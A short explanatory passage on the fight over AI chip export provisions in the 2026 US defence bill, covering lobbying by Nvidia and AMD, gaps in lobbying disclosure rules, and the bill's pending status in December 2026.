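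Opponents wanted Congress to leave chips out of the defence bill. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, the former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) argued that Congress could protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. Similar objections had succeeded in 2025, when the White House lobbied against the GAIN AI Act and lawmakers dropped it.

Lobbying disclosures will show little about how hard Nvidia and AMD fought the bills this time. Companies that employ lobbyists report to Congress every quarter on how much they spent, which issues they worked on, and which chambers and agencies they contacted. They do not have to say what they asked for or which officials they met. Chief executives who spend less than a fifth of their time on lobbying do not count as lobbyists, so meetings like Huang's with Trump can go unrecorded. The reports for October to December 2026, which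 cover the weeks after the dinner, are not due until 20 January 2027.

None of the bills was law by 5 December. Congressional leaders had yet to publish the final text of the defence bill, and both chambers still had to vote on it before it went to Trump. He could veto it, but when he vetoed an earlier defence bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him.
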